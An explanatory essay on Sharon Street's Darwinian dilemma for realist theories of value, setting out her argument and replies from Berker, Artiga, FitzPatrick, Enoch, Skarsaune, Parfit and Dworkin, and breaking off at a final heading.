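# Sharon Street's Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value

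## What Street means by realism, and how evolution shaped our values

The Darwinian dilemma is an argument in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what value judgements are about and what, if anything, makes them true. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the American philosopher Sharon Street directed it against realism about value, roughly the view that some things are good or worth doing regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them.

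Street's argument concerns an old question, which is whether things are valuable because we value them or we value them because they are valuable. Socrates raised a religious version when he asked whether an act is pious because the gods love it, or whether the gods love it because it is pious. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Selim Berker (2014) gives a secular version, asking whether a person has reason to do something because her attitudes favour it, or whether her attitudes favour it because she has reason to do it. Realists hold that, at least some of the time, we value things because they are valuable.

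Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value, and that realists must explain how this influence relates to the independent truths about value they believe in. If there is no relation, selection has pushed our judgements in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and most of them are probably false. If selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, the realist is offering a biological hypothesis. Street thinks a simpler hypothesis is better, namely that certain judgements spread because they led our ancestors to act in ways that helped them reproduce. She concludes that we should give up realism and accept that value depends, in the end, on the attitudes of creatures who value things.

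### Realism and independence

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A friend's illness is a normative reason to visit her, even if nobody does. Street limits her argument to reasons for action, though she thinks a similar argument would work for reasons for belief. She uses "evaluative truths" to mean truths about normative reasons, about what someone ought to do, and about what is good, worthwhile, right or wrong. These truths need not be moral. If it is worth staying alive, for example, that is an evaluative truth too.

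Evaluative attitudes are states of mind in which people, and perhaps some animals, are for or against things. They include desires, approval and disapproval, and judgements about reasons or value. They also include a more primitive, unreflective tendency to feel that one thing calls for another, as a child's crying seems to call for comfort.

Realism about value, in Street's sense, is the view that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Antirealists about value deny this.

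"Independently" needs qualifying, because many evaluative truths are about people's attitudes. Street's example is the statement that Hitler was morally depraved. Had Hitler valued peace and universal human rights instead of dictatorial power and genocide, the statement would have been false, so its truth depends in part on what he valued. Realists accept this, but they hold that, given what he did value, he was depraved regardless of what anyone else thinks, and regardless of what Hitler himself thought or would have thought after any amount of reflection. The realist philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau calls this kind of independence stance-independence.

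An antirealist can hold that some sincere opinions about value are mistaken, and Street uses a constructivist view to show how. Constructivism here is the kind of antirealism on which a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own evaluative standpoint. The version Street describes relies on reflective equilibrium, the state a person would reach by testing her judgements against each other and against the facts, and revising them until they cohere. On this view, she has a reason to do something if, in that state, she would judge that she has one. For example, a man may think that a stranger's belonging to another group is a reason to treat the stranger worse. If he would abandon that judgement after such testing, he is mistaken by the standard of his own attitudes, however firmly he holds it now. Someone can also have a reason that has never occurred to her, if she would recognise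 it in reflective equilibrium.

So both sides agree that thinking something is a reason does not make it one. They disagree about whether any evaluative truth is independent of the whole set of attitudes that we hold or would hold on reflection. They can still agree on method, since philosophers widely accept reflective equilibrium as the way to work out what is valuable. A realist uses it to search for truths that would hold even if the search failed, whereas this kind of constructivist thinks a judgement about reasons is true because the process would lead to it.

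Realists disagree about what evaluative truths are. Non-naturalists hold that these truths are irreducible to natural facts and cause nothing. Street places Thomas Nagel, Ronald Dworkin, Shafer-Landau and, with some hesitation, T. M. Scanlon in this group, while granting that most of them might dislike the label. Value naturalists hold that evaluative facts are identical with natural facts, or constituted by them, much as water is identical with H2O. On this view, evaluative facts can be causes. Only some naturalists expect that we will one day be able to specify which natural facts the evaluative facts are.

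Street's argument targets non-naturalism and some versions of value naturalism. It does not target versions on which our attitudes determine which natural facts are the evaluative ones. Peter Railton, for example, proposed in 1986 that a person's own good is, roughly, what she would desire to desire if she had full information. If Ann, fully informed, would want to want a long life, then a long life is part of her good, but it would stop being so if her attitudes changed enough. Street classes this view as antirealist. To count as a realist in Street's sense, a naturalist must say that a long life could be part of Ann's good even if Ann didn't care about it and still wouldn't if she knew all the facts.

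The line between realism and antirealism is harder to draw than this suggests. Berker's example is preference utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right because it serves everyone's preferences better than the alternatives would. Preferences are evaluative attitudes, so the theory seems to count as antirealist, although most philosophers would think a realist could accept it. As Berker reads her, Street handles this by asking whether the principle that preferences make acts right itself holds independently of our attitudes. If it does, the theory is realist. But by that test David Lewis and Bernard Williams, whom she cites as antirealists, no longer qualify. Berker doubts that anyone except Street has defended such a thorough antirealism while still believing that there are evaluative truths. If he is right, her conclusion is much more radical than her list of allies suggests.

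### The evolutionary premise

The argument's first premise is that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on the content of human evaluative judgements, meaning which things we judge to be good or bad. Street allows that culture, history, rational reflection and random changes in gene frequency have also influenced these judgements.

Street begins by noting that a creature's values can greatly affect its chances of surviving and reproducing. An animal that took danger to its life as a reason to do something would run off cliffs and seek out its predators, and it would leave few descendants with the same tendency. She explicitly assumes that creatures tend to act on their evaluative judgements and that other attitudes do not cancel the effect. Over a long enough history, one would expect strong selection for some evaluative tendencies and against others.

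The values people hold today fit that expectation. Street lists six very common judgements and sets a reversed version beside each. People generally take the fact that something would help them survive as a reason to do it, and hardly anyone takes it as a reason against. We think we owe more to our own children than to complete strangers, and that someone who has treated us well has given us a reason to treat her well in return. We could instead have thought that we owe more to strangers, or that good treatment is a reason to harm the person who gave it. Street says that if the reversed judgements predominated among our deepest values across times and cultures, that would be powerful evidence against her premise.

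For survival the biological explanation is obvious. For children and other relatives it comes from kin selection, the process by which a gene for helping relatives spreads because those relatives are likely to carry copies of it. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives its simplest form:

b > c/r

Here c is the reproductive cost to the helper, b is the reproductive benefit to the recipient, and r is the probability that the two share a given gene through common descent. Between parent and child r is 1/2, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Between full cousins r is 1/8, so the benefit has to be more than eight times the cost. One would therefore expect a tendency to favour one's children over more distant relations, and relations over strangers.

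Robert Trivers's 1971 theory of reciprocal altruism covers returned favours. It holds that helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the non-relative is likely to return the help later. This works only where individuals meet repeatedly and can recognise one another. Street also uses the theory to explain two more of her six judgements, that altruists deserve praise and that people who do deliberate harm deserve to be shunned or punished. Both theories explain why a tendency is common in a population. They do not explain why a particular woman is devoted to her brother, and Street does not use them for that purpose.

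Her other evidence is the continuity between our values and the behaviour of our nearest relatives. She wrote in 2006 that chimpanzees seem to feel, at some basic level, that helping their offspring is called for, as is returning the favour when a companion has groomed them, shared food or backed them in a struggle over rank. She admitted that these claims needed to be stated more precisely and properly tested.

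Twenty years of further research support Street most clearly on kin. Studies of Japanese macaques, for instance, have found that the monkeys tend to direct help that takes effort or risk, such as defence against attack, towards close relatives. The evidence on reciprocity is more mixed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes clear-cut cases outside our species as relatively few. Still, van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026), in *Social interdependencies*, cite several primate studies in which an animal was more likely to help another after being groomed by it. They propose that felt obligation began with parental care, and that the same mechanisms later evolved to operate in bonds with kin and then with unrelated partners.

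Food is a harder test of reciprocity, because apes tend to compete over it and observers in the wild have trouble separating reciprocity from kinship. Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023) therefore used unrelated animals, ten chimpanzees and two bonobos, in *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*. Each subject watched a partner choose twice in a row, either food for both of them or food for the partner alone. The experimenters rigged the apparatus so the partner's choice only looked free. When the subject's own turn came, it chose food for both more often than its earlier baseline if the partner had seemed generous, and less often if the partner had seemed selfish. The sample was tiny, and the subject gave up nothing by being generous, since it got its own piece of food either way. But this is the kind of behavior Street had in mind.

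Van Schaik and colleagues offer two ways of describing the same ape behaviour, one in terms of obligations and the other in terms of motivations alone. Street's argument needs only something close to the second. They also report little evidence that primates impose norms on others, so the human habit of praising altruists and condemning wrongdoers as bystanders has no well-established counterpart in other primates. The continuity between humans and other primates is strongest in care of offspring and in dealings between two partners.

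### From inherited tendencies to considered judgements

On Street's account, the capacity for evaluative judgement arrived late and was built on much older habits of motivation, so selection did not begin by shaping which judgements our ancestors made. Full evaluative judgement, as she understands it, requires language and the ability to step back from a judgement and question it. Animals were feeding and defending their young long before any creature could think "this would help my child, and that is a reason to do it".

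Selection can act on a trait only if the trait is heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the variation between individuals. Genes are unlikely to explain why one person accepts, and another rejects, the principle that one ought to help those who help you. Culture and upbringing are much more likely explanations. Street therefore thinks selection acted on what she calls "basic evaluative tendencies", which are unreflective, non-linguistic tendencies to feel a pull towards some response. Examples are the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, or a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its infant demands protection. She thinks it plausible that such tendencies were heritable for much of our evolutionary history.

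Selection therefore influenced our judgements indirectly, by shaping evaluative tendencies that had a large effect on what we came to judge. These tendencies do not dictate our judgements, since a person can notice an inclination, decide it is bad and fight it. Street also thinks it likely that selection made us above all flexible in our values, with strong leanings only on core matters such as survival, offspring and reciprocity.

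Street's argument needs the counterfactual claim that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been very different too, in roughly matching ways. She asks us to imagine that we had evolved more like lions. Men would often feel that the situation demanded killing children who were not their own, and women would not much hold it against them and would welcome their advances soon afterwards. Had we evolved more like bonobos, sex with all kinds of partners would seem called for in all kinds of circumstances. If we resembled the social insects, whose sterile workers spend their lives tending the queen and the nest, we might feel an overwhelming devotion to the community and see our own survival as good only to the extent that it was useful to everyone else.

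Street presumes that creatures with very different inclinations from ours, such as a lion's, would have arrived at quite different moral outlooks once they could talk and reflect. She doesn't specify exactly how tendencies lead to judgements, and her claim allows for a great deal of argument and reform along the way. Anyone who rejects it would have to believe that reflective beings with a lion's inclinations would have ended up with much the same values as we have.

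Street's argument is conditional, following Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). If the evolutionary facts are roughly as she speculates, then certain philosophical conclusions follow. Evolutionary psychology was a fairly new field when she wrote, and she warns against its best-known error, the assumption that every trait we observe is an adaptation. She says she is sceptical of the details of her own account but thinks its outlines are certain enough to build on. At the end of the paper, she argues that any cause could raise the same problem for realists if it had shaped our values extensively enough and the best explanation of its influence did not involve independent evaluative truths. A critic who thinks culture, rather than selection, did most to shape our values would still have to answer that version of the argument.

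## The dilemma: evolution as distortion or as a guide to truth

If selection shaped our values as deeply as Street thinks, realists need to say what its influence has to do with the independent truths they believe in. Her 2006 argument that they have no good answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had a tremendous influence on which value judgements people make.
2. If realism is true, some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes.
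3. Either selection's influence bears no relation to those truths, or it bears some relation to them.
4. If it bears no relation to them, most of our value judgements are probably false.
5. It is implausible that most of our value judgements are false.
6. If it bears some relation to them, selection must have favoured certain judgements because they were true.
7. That is a worse scientific explanation of our judgements than one that leaves evaluative truth out.
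8. So realism is false.

"Relation" is vague, since any two things stand in some relation. As Berker points out, Street makes the question clearer in later papers, where she asks whether selection tended to push our judgements towards the independent truths. If it pushed them away, or in directions that were random with respect to the truth, that counts as "no relation". Philosophers call the two options the horns of the dilemma. Street discusses "no relation" first and Berker discusses it second, but the order doesn't affect the argument.

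### If selection had nothing to do with the truth

Street compares the realist who denies any relation between selection and evaluative truth to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat may reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Similarly, selection may sometimes have pushed us towards a judgement that happens to be true, but for most of our judgements to be true, this would have had to happen again and again. A creature could make a huge number of different value judgements without contradicting itself, and selection favoured ours for their effects on reproduction. Street thinks it would be an extraordinary fluke if these were also the true ones, and a very convenient one for the realist.

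In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Marc Artiga (2015) reconstructs the argument to reach a weaker conclusion, that our moral judgements are unjustified. Similarly, if you discovered that you believe Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* only because you swallowed a pill that produces this belief, you would lose your grounds for holding it, even though it is true. This version needs no estimate of how many possible value judgements are true, whereas Street needs one because she concludes that most of ours are probably false.

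### Can reflection correct the distortion?

An obvious objection is that people can correct for evolution's influence by reasoning about their values, as they have done for thousands of years. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but she doesn't think it can bring us closer to the truth if the judgements we began with had nothing to do with the truth. When we seek reflective equilibrium, we judge some of our values by others, which we hold fixed for the moment. Someone may give up the idea that strangers matter less, for example, because she thinks pain is equally bad whoever feels it. But that thought is also a value judgement that selection may have influenced. If most of our starting judgements were off track, Street argues, we have been using distorted judgements to assess one another.

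Street argues that science avoids the same problem, even though scientists also test their judgements against other judgements. In her view, we have no reason to think most of our early factual judgements were mistaken, since it helped our ancestors to be right about their surroundings.

William FitzPatrick thinks Street's reply about reflection assumes too much. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking of Ethical Realism* (2015), he accepts that reflection would do little good if evolutionary influence had saturated nearly all the judgements we reflect on. But he sees no reason for a realist to grant that the influence is so pervasive.

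FitzPatrick makes the positive case for reflection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*. If someone believes there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000, we normally explain her belief by the proof that convinced her, not by the lives of hunter-gatherers, even though evolution gave us the brains we use for mathematics. FitzPatrick thinks people can reason about morality with the same kind of independence, though they don't always do so. A person may believe human trafficking is wrong because it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims' rights. If realism is true, those features may be what make it wrong, and she may hold her belief because she has recognised them. He also points to moral views that selection would hardly have encouraged, such as that we should impoverish ourselves to help distant strangers or that people should stop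 having children.

These examples show that reasoning can take people a long way from what selection favoured, but not that the reasoning started in the right place. Someone who concludes that people should stop having children may well have started from the thought that suffering is bad, and it is easy to see why selection would have favoured creatures that tried to avoid suffering. FitzPatrick's answer to Street works only if people reached enough basic moral judgements independently of selection, while Street's argument requires that they reached very few that way. The evidence that selection gave us strong leanings about survival, offspring and reciprocity doesn't settle how many there are, especially as Street thinks selection left us flexible about much else.

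If Street is right about reflection, a realist who denies any relation has to accept that most of our value judgements are probably false. Street calls this result implausible and treats it as a reason to give up realism. Berker objects that she dismisses it without argument. Skepticism about value, like skepticism about the external world, is a position philosophers have to reckon with. In later work Street argues that we must reject it to keep making value judgements at all. Berker replies that this shows, at most, that nobody can coherently accept skepticism and keep making value judgements, which doesn't make skepticism false. He concludes that Street's argument, if it works, establishes only that either antirealism or skepticism is true.

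A realist could therefore keep her realism by accepting that we know little or nothing about what is valuable, but few would want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines traditional moral realism as including the claim that we can know at least some moral truths, so a realist of that kind cannot take this option.

### Returning a favour, explained twice

Street thinks realists do better to say that there is a relation. We believe that many of our value judgements are true, and selection pushed us towards many of these, so the overlap calls for an explanation. The most natural one for a realist is what Street calls the tracking account, the hypothesis that selection favoured certain value judgements because they were true and because grasping such truths helped our ancestors reproduce. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested something similar to her in correspondence. He wrote that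 selection may have favoured us for our ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured cheetahs for their speed and giraffes for their long necks.

Street prefers the adaptive link account, which holds that selection favoured certain value judgements because they led our ancestors to respond to their circumstances in ways that aided reproduction. She compares a value judgement to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and to the mechanism that shuts a Venus flytrap on an insect. Each links a circumstance to a useful response. People can question and revise their judgements, unlike their reflexes, but Street thinks the two serve the same evolutionary function.

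People today generally think that if someone has helped you, you have a reason to help her in return. On the tracking account, such reasons exist whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If an early human shared meat from a good hunt with a neighbour, for example, the neighbour had a reason to share with her later. According to the account, people today think they should return favours because ancestors who were better at recognising these reasons had an advantage and left more descendants.

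On the adaptive link account, the neighbour feels that the gift calls for something in return, so he shares his own meat when he has some. The woman keeps sharing with him, and both eat on days when they would otherwise have gone hungry. People with this tendency left more descendants than people who took the meat and gave nothing back. This explanation would work just as well if there were no independent truth about what the neighbour had reason to do.

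On either account the neighbour has to keep track of who gave him meat. Street attributes this to factual judgement. The value judgement instead connects the fact that the woman helped him with the response of helping her.

### Which explanation is better?

Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly better than the tracking account by ordinary scientific standards. One advantage she claims for it is simplicity, since it doesn't mention independent evaluative truths. Artiga objects that the dilemma assumes realism to see what follows. On that assumption, the truths exist whichever account is right, so neither account posits more than the other. If Street drops the assumption, he adds, she is only repeating the old complaint that realists believe in more things than antirealists do, and evolution does nothing to support that complaint.

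Artiga is right that simplicity can't decide the matter by itself. But something can exist and still have no place in an explanation. The moon exists, but adding it to an explanation of a flat tyre that already mentions a nail makes the explanation worse, unless the moon explains something the nail doesn't. So a truth about reasons belongs in the explanation of the shared meat only if it explains something about it that the adaptive link account doesn't.

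Street finds it obscure how grasping evaluative truths could have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Many truths are useless to a given animal. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and developing and maintaining the ability would take energy. The benefit of noticing a predator is much clearer, since the predator may otherwise eat the animal. The irreducible evaluative truths of the non-naturalists cannot physically harm anyone, so non-naturalists need some other explanation of why it helped to grasp them. Value naturalists are better placed, because natural facts have effects, though Street thinks the dilemma returns for them in another form.

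The same point explains why Street's argument doesn't cast doubt on our judgements about fires and predators. Selection also shaped our ability to judge that there is a fire ahead. But to explain why such judgements were useful, we have to say that there really were fires, which burned people who failed to notice them. The tracking account is the better explanation here. Street thinks we can explain why judgements about returning favours were useful, however, without supposing that they were true.

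She also argues that the tracking account explains too little. Many of the judgements that count as true on this account are the ones we would expect if selection had favoured whatever helped people reproduce, regardless of truth. A defender of the tracking account has to explain this coincidence, as well as why people commonly make judgements that seem false. For example, people have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This makes sense on the adaptive link account, because those who favoured their own group were mostly helping relatives and people likely to help them back. Anyone who thinks the bias is mistaken can't explain it by saying that outsiders really matter less.

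A realist might answer that our grasp of evaluative truth is imperfect, as our eyesight is. She would then have to explain why it goes wrong in just the direction that helped our ancestors reproduce. She might also suggest that the many people who now reject this bias have come to see the truth. But Street can explain their rejection of it too, since people often reject an evaluative tendency because it conflicts with their other values.

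The two accounts also differ on why people don't make certain possible judgements, such as that plants are more valuable than human beings, or that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it. According to the adaptive link account, tendencies to make such judgements would have been useless or harmful to our ancestors. According to the tracking account, people don't make these judgements because they are false. Street thinks the tracking explanation just repeats that we disbelieve them, without helping us understand why.

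Artiga argues that the comparison is misguided, because both accounts could be true. Crickets have tiny hairs that detect moving air, often a sign of an approaching predator, and they move away when the hairs are triggered. To explain why this system evolved, we need to mention both that the signal was right often enough and that the cricket responded to it. An accurate signal would have been no use to a cricket that stayed where it was. Artiga concludes that it is unfair to reject the tracking account on the grounds that grasping moral truths would not have helped anyone by itself, since the same is true of any accurate representation.

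Artiga is right that the two accounts are compatible, but this gives us no reason to accept the tracking account, and he doesn't claim that it does. We need the predator to explain why the cricket's signal was worth having. In the case of the meat, we need the gift and the sharing that followed, but it is still unclear why we would also need a truth about reasons.

### Moral insight as a byproduct

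A realist might give up the idea that selection favoured moral insight directly. Selection surely didn't favour our ancestors for their ability to do astrophysics. We can do astrophysics because of abilities that evolved for other reasons, and perhaps the same is true of our ability to grasp evaluative truths.

Street argues that if the original ability had nothing to do with evaluative truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence that it let us grasp them. Byproducts are common in evolution, but she thinks that grasping independent evaluative truths would take a complicated and highly specialised ability. She argues that it is no more plausible that such an ability arose by accident than that the fully developed human eye did. If instead the original ability already included some basic grasp of value, the realist has to explain where that grasp came from, which leads back to the tracking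 account. Astrophysics doesn't face this problem, because it extends an older ability to learn about our physical surroundings, and that ability did help our ancestors.

FitzPatrick thinks we can grasp normative truths through our general capacity for critical reasoning and our capacity to use normative concepts, just as general reasoning is enough for metaphysics. We therefore don't need a special moral faculty comparable to the eye, which makes the byproduct hypothesis much less far-fetched. But he grants that the reasoning works only if our minds are free enough from distorting evolutionary influence. His answer therefore depends on how many of the judgements we reason from are independent of selection, which he and Street also disagree about in the case of reflection.

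### Gaps in the adaptive link account

Berker thinks the adaptive link account is incomplete as it stands. It explains value judgements by the behaviour they produce. But if producing behaviour were their only benefit, we could have evolved the motives without the judgements, which would presumably have taken fewer resources. A man who wants to share meat with people who have fed him will do so whether or not he thinks he has a reason to.

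Street says in a note that she isn't fully explaining why we make value judgements. She suggests that the answer has to do with flexibility, since a creature that can take one thing as a reason for another can adapt its behaviour far more than one that acts only on reflex. This explains why we don't act on reflex alone, but desires are flexible too, and Berker asks why we needed anything more than desires. He suggests a possible addition from Gibbard, that people with language influence one another's judgements by discussing them. People can argue about whether the neighbour ought to share his meat in a way that they can't argue about whether he wants to.

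The objection is weaker when applied to the basic evaluative tendencies that came before full judgements, since these are already motives of a kind. Street's larger argument also depends only on the claim that selection greatly influenced what we value, regardless of why we came to make judgements about value.

Berker also doubts that every value judgement motivates. Someone who thinks she has conclusive reason to do something will usually feel at least some inclination to do it. But someone who thinks she is permitted, though not required, to take a second helping may feel no inclination either way. The same may be true of someone who thinks she has a reason to do something but that other reasons heavily outweigh it. If such judgements have no distinctive effect on behaviour, selection can't have favoured them for that effect.

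Berker accepts that the mechanism Street describes may be part of the full explanation, but he expects that explanation to be much less simple than the adaptive link account. This reduces the advantage in simplicity, one of the advantages she claims over the tracking account. It does little to support the tracking account, since it is still unclear why grasping independent truths about what they were merely permitted to do would have led our ancestors to have more children.

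### Another option for realists

Berker's more serious objection is to the sixth step of the argument, the claim that a realist who accepts a relation must accept the tracking account. Street insists that "There is no other way to go." She reasons that, for a realist, evaluative truths are independent of our attitudes, so if selection shaped those attitudes without tracking the truths, it must have pushed us away from them or in directions unrelated to them.

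Berker replies that Street uses "tracking" in two senses. In the broad sense, selection tracked the truth if it tended to bring our judgements into line with independent evaluative truths, for whatever reason. In the narrow sense, it did so because making true judgements helped our ancestors reproduce. Anyone who thinks selection pushed us towards the truth is committed to the broad claim. But Street's scientific objections apply only to the narrow claim, and she hasn't shown that the realist must accept it.

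Drawing on the philosopher Fred Dretske, Artiga describes one way the broad claim could be true without the narrow one. Suppose a state of an animal's brain tends to occur when a certain condition holds, and by chance it triggers a movement that is useful in that condition. Selection preserves this arrangement because of the movement. On Dretske's theory, the brain state comes to represent the condition only after this selection, so selection can't have favoured it for its accuracy. This doesn't help the realist much, however, because it assumes that the brain state and the condition already tended to occur together. If the condition is an independent truth about what the animal has reason to do, the realist still has to explain that correlation.

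A more promising idea is that two things can go together because a third explains both. For example, low air pressure causes both a barometer's fall and the storm that follows, though neither causes the other. Several realists have proposed third-factor explanations of this kind, in which something such as survival both made a judgement advantageous and makes it true.

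## Realist explanations of the match, and Street's 2016 reply to Dworkin

Realists who offer third-factor explanations hope to show that the match between our value judgements and the independent truths is no more puzzling than the match between McDonald's restaurants and golden arches. Jeroen Hopster (2019) notes in *Striking coincidences* that Street uses this example herself. Only half of the realists' explanation is causal, because the third factor is supposed to make many of our judgements true by being good.

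### Survival as the third factor

David Enoch, a non-naturalist, proposed the best-known explanation of this kind in 2010. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good, whatever anyone thinks of it.
2. Selection favoured value judgements that led our ancestors to do what helped them survive.
3. Since survival is good, what helps people survive tends to be good too.
4. So the judgements that selection favoured tend to be true.

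The judgement that it is good to feed one's children spread because children who are fed are more likely to survive. If survival is good, the judgement is also true, but our ancestors didn't have to detect this truth to benefit from the judgement. Enoch can therefore accept Street's adaptive link account of why the judgement spread, and her scientific objections to the tracking account don't apply to him. Robert Nozick had similarly observed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that helping one's relatives increases fitness through the same features that make it ethical.

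Enoch doesn't think the match is perfect. People make plenty of mistakes about value, so he aims to show only that we are somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. Even that would help the realist a good deal, because Street's argument that reflection can't correct our values assumes that the judgements we began with were unrelated to the truth. If those judgements were somewhat reliable, we could use them to correct our mistakes.

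Hopster doubts that the goodness of survival provides even this much. Killing rivals' offspring, exploiting other people and cheating one's group can all promote survival or reproduction, but few realists think them good. The people Street imagines with the inclinations of lions could repeat Enoch's explanation almost word for word, so it would not explain why we, rather than they, are right about killing other men's children. Enoch could add more goods to his explanation, but Hopster thinks this would look ad hoc unless Enoch had a reason to add them other than answering Street.

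### Skarsaune's argument from pleasure

Other realists have chosen a different third factor. In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Knut Skarsaune (2011) starts from the claim, which he doesn't try to prove, that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. He argues that Street's dilemma doesn't threaten realism whether this claim is true or false.

Suppose pleasure is good. Selection made our ancestors take pleasure in nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and standing in the group, because those who enjoyed these things pursued them harder and left more descendants. People came to judge that the things they enjoyed were good, and these judgements tend to be true if pleasure is good. On this view, selection made certain activities pleasant, which both gave them value and led us to value them, but it didn't make pleasure itself good. Skarsaune calls this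 match between value and judgement a "pre-established harmony", a phrase he takes from Enoch.

If the claim is false, then so are many ordinary judgements, such as that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic than without. Skarsaune accepts that selection would then have led us badly astray. But he doesn't think this counts against realism, because the widespread error that realism implies in this case would be real.

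Skarsaune may be right that realism has no embarrassing consequence in either case, but his argument doesn't show which case we are in. Someone who wonders whether to trust her judgement that pain is bad learns only that many of her other judgements depend on it.

Skarsaune's explanation also leaves out tendencies that don't work through pleasure and pain, and he names three of Street's examples: returning like for like, admiring altruists and favouring one's own group. He replies that these have a weaker hold on us. Christian ethics rejects the first, Nietzsche rejected the second, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the third, whereas hardly anyone can help thinking it is bad to starve or to break a leg. This is a fair point about how easily people can give up a judgement, but it less clearly applies to judgements about what parents owe their children. Those seem at least as hard to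 give up as judgements about pain, and few people would explain them by the pleasure that children bring.

Street had anticipated an appeal to pain in 2006. She argued that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it unreflectively takes it as a reason to make it stop. If so, the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude and can't be an example of independent value. A realist who denies this has to allow that creatures might naturally enjoy pain and seek it out. Skarsaune answers that Street runs together disliking a sensation, being moved to avoid it and judging that it is bad. Disliking may well be part of what pain is, but realists such as Parfit and Nagel never claimed that value is independent of what we like and dislike in this sense. They claim that someone in pain who judges that the pain isn't bad is mistaken. Skarsaune's view seems realist even by the test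 Berker finds in Street, since he holds that the principle that pleasure is good doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

### Do these explanations beg the question?

Street's main objection to third-factor explanations is that they are "trivially question-begging". She asks why we should think selection led us to true value judgements, and Enoch answers by assuming one of the judgements it led us to, that survival is good.

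Creatures might have evolved to value counting blades of grass above everything else because the habit happened to keep them near their food. They could then argue that counting grass is good, that selection led them to judge it good, and that selection therefore led them to the truth. If almost any evolved creature could defend its own values in this way, our ability to do so is no evidence that ours are correct.

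Parfit thought Street was asking for something impossible. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagines a whimsical despot who orders us to show that a clock is telling the right time without assuming anything about what the right time is. We couldn't do it, but this wouldn't show that the clock was wrong. Similarly, nobody could show that selection led us to true judgements about value without assuming anything about which judgements are true.

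The philosopher Richard Chappell, who defends Parfit here, adds that we would have to rely on our own values to assess anyone else's. If we met an alien species, it would be sensible to assess the reliability of its moral judgements by looking at the judgements themselves. We would think they were broadly right if the aliens were kind to other sentient beings, however they came to make those judgements, but not if they enjoyed torture. Chappell admits that this method won't persuade someone who doubts our own reliability, but he doesn't think that means we have to set our moral beliefs aside.

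Parfit is right that failing the despot's test is no evidence against the clock. But people usually have some reason to trust a clock, such as knowing that somebody set it by another one. If you learned that whoever set it had paid no attention to the time, you would stop relying on it until you could check it. Street thinks we are in this position with our values, and that we can't get out of it by checking them against one another.

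### Dworkin's view from inside morality

Street returned to the issue in "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It", which circulated as a draft in 2010 and appeared in *Oxford Studies in Metaethics* in 2016. It replies to "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It" (1996), in which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues that nobody can judge morality as a whole from outside it.

Dworkin does not object to what he calls internal skepticism, which rejects some moral claims on the strength of others. For example, someone may deny that any sexual act is wrong in itself because she thinks that only suffering is bad in itself. External skeptics claim to need no moral premise. They say that genocide is wrong but that its wrongness isn't a matter of objective fact, and they base this claim on a theory about what exists or how we can know things.

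Dworkin thinks this position is an illusion. If a woman says that abortion is wrong, and adds that it is really and objectively wrong, whatever anyone feels about it, he thinks the addition is only a more emphatic or elaborate moral claim. Denying it is also taking a moral position, so the denial needs moral reasons. He also rejects the demand that moral facts help cause our moral beliefs. In his view, a causal test suits beliefs about physical objects, because those objects can act on our nervous systems, but moral facts aren't supposed to work that way.

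Dworkin therefore thinks that discoveries about the causes of our moral convictions can't refute them without a moral premise. Suppose you are well off and think justice requires higher taxes to help the poor. Scientists then prove that people form moral views only out of self-interest, often unconsciously. Dworkin says you still have no reason to change your mind about taxes, because your arguments for them weren't about your psychology. He says you should count it "a piece of luck" that your interests and justice coincide. He is discussing self-interest rather than evolution, but Street treats the remark as his answer to her problem. This seems fair, since he also says it is plainly a mistake to think that a successful Darwinian explanation of moral concern would have skeptical implications.

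Street argues on Dworkin's terms. According to *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on her draft, she grants that external skepticism fails and that the claim that moral truth is independent is itself a moral claim. She then asks what reason we have to accept that claim, given everything else we believe. This argument is internal in Dworkin's sense, so he can't dismiss it as an attempt to judge morality from outside.

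### A puzzle that doesn't need Darwin

Street's argument in the chapter starts from two ways of looking at ourselves. When we decide what to do, we assume that our judgements about what is worthwhile are mostly true. When we study ourselves scientifically, we see that causes such as upbringing, social pressure and natural selection produced these judgements. If we accept both views, we have to believe that these causes led us to judgements that are mostly true. Street calls the problem of explaining this match the practical/theoretical puzzle.

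The puzzle develops her remark in 2006 that any good scientific explanation of our value judgements, Darwinian or not, is a problem for realists.

Street considers three accounts of the match between our evaluative judgements and the evaluative truth. An antirealist can say that the truth about our reasons is a complicated function of the judgements that causes led us to make, so we should expect a rough match. A realist can say that evaluative truths caused our judgements, much as predators caused our ancestors' beliefs about predators. Or a realist can say, like Dworkin, that the match is a lucky coincidence that needs no further explanation.

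Non-naturalists can't give the causal answer, but many value naturalists can, and Hopster points out that the puzzle contains no argument against them. To reject their answer, Street has to rely on her 2006 case against the tracking account. She describes the chapter as aiming at "a completely general argument against normative realism", but if Hopster is right, the argument covers every form of realism only when combined with the Darwinian argument it was supposed to extend.

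### The normative lottery

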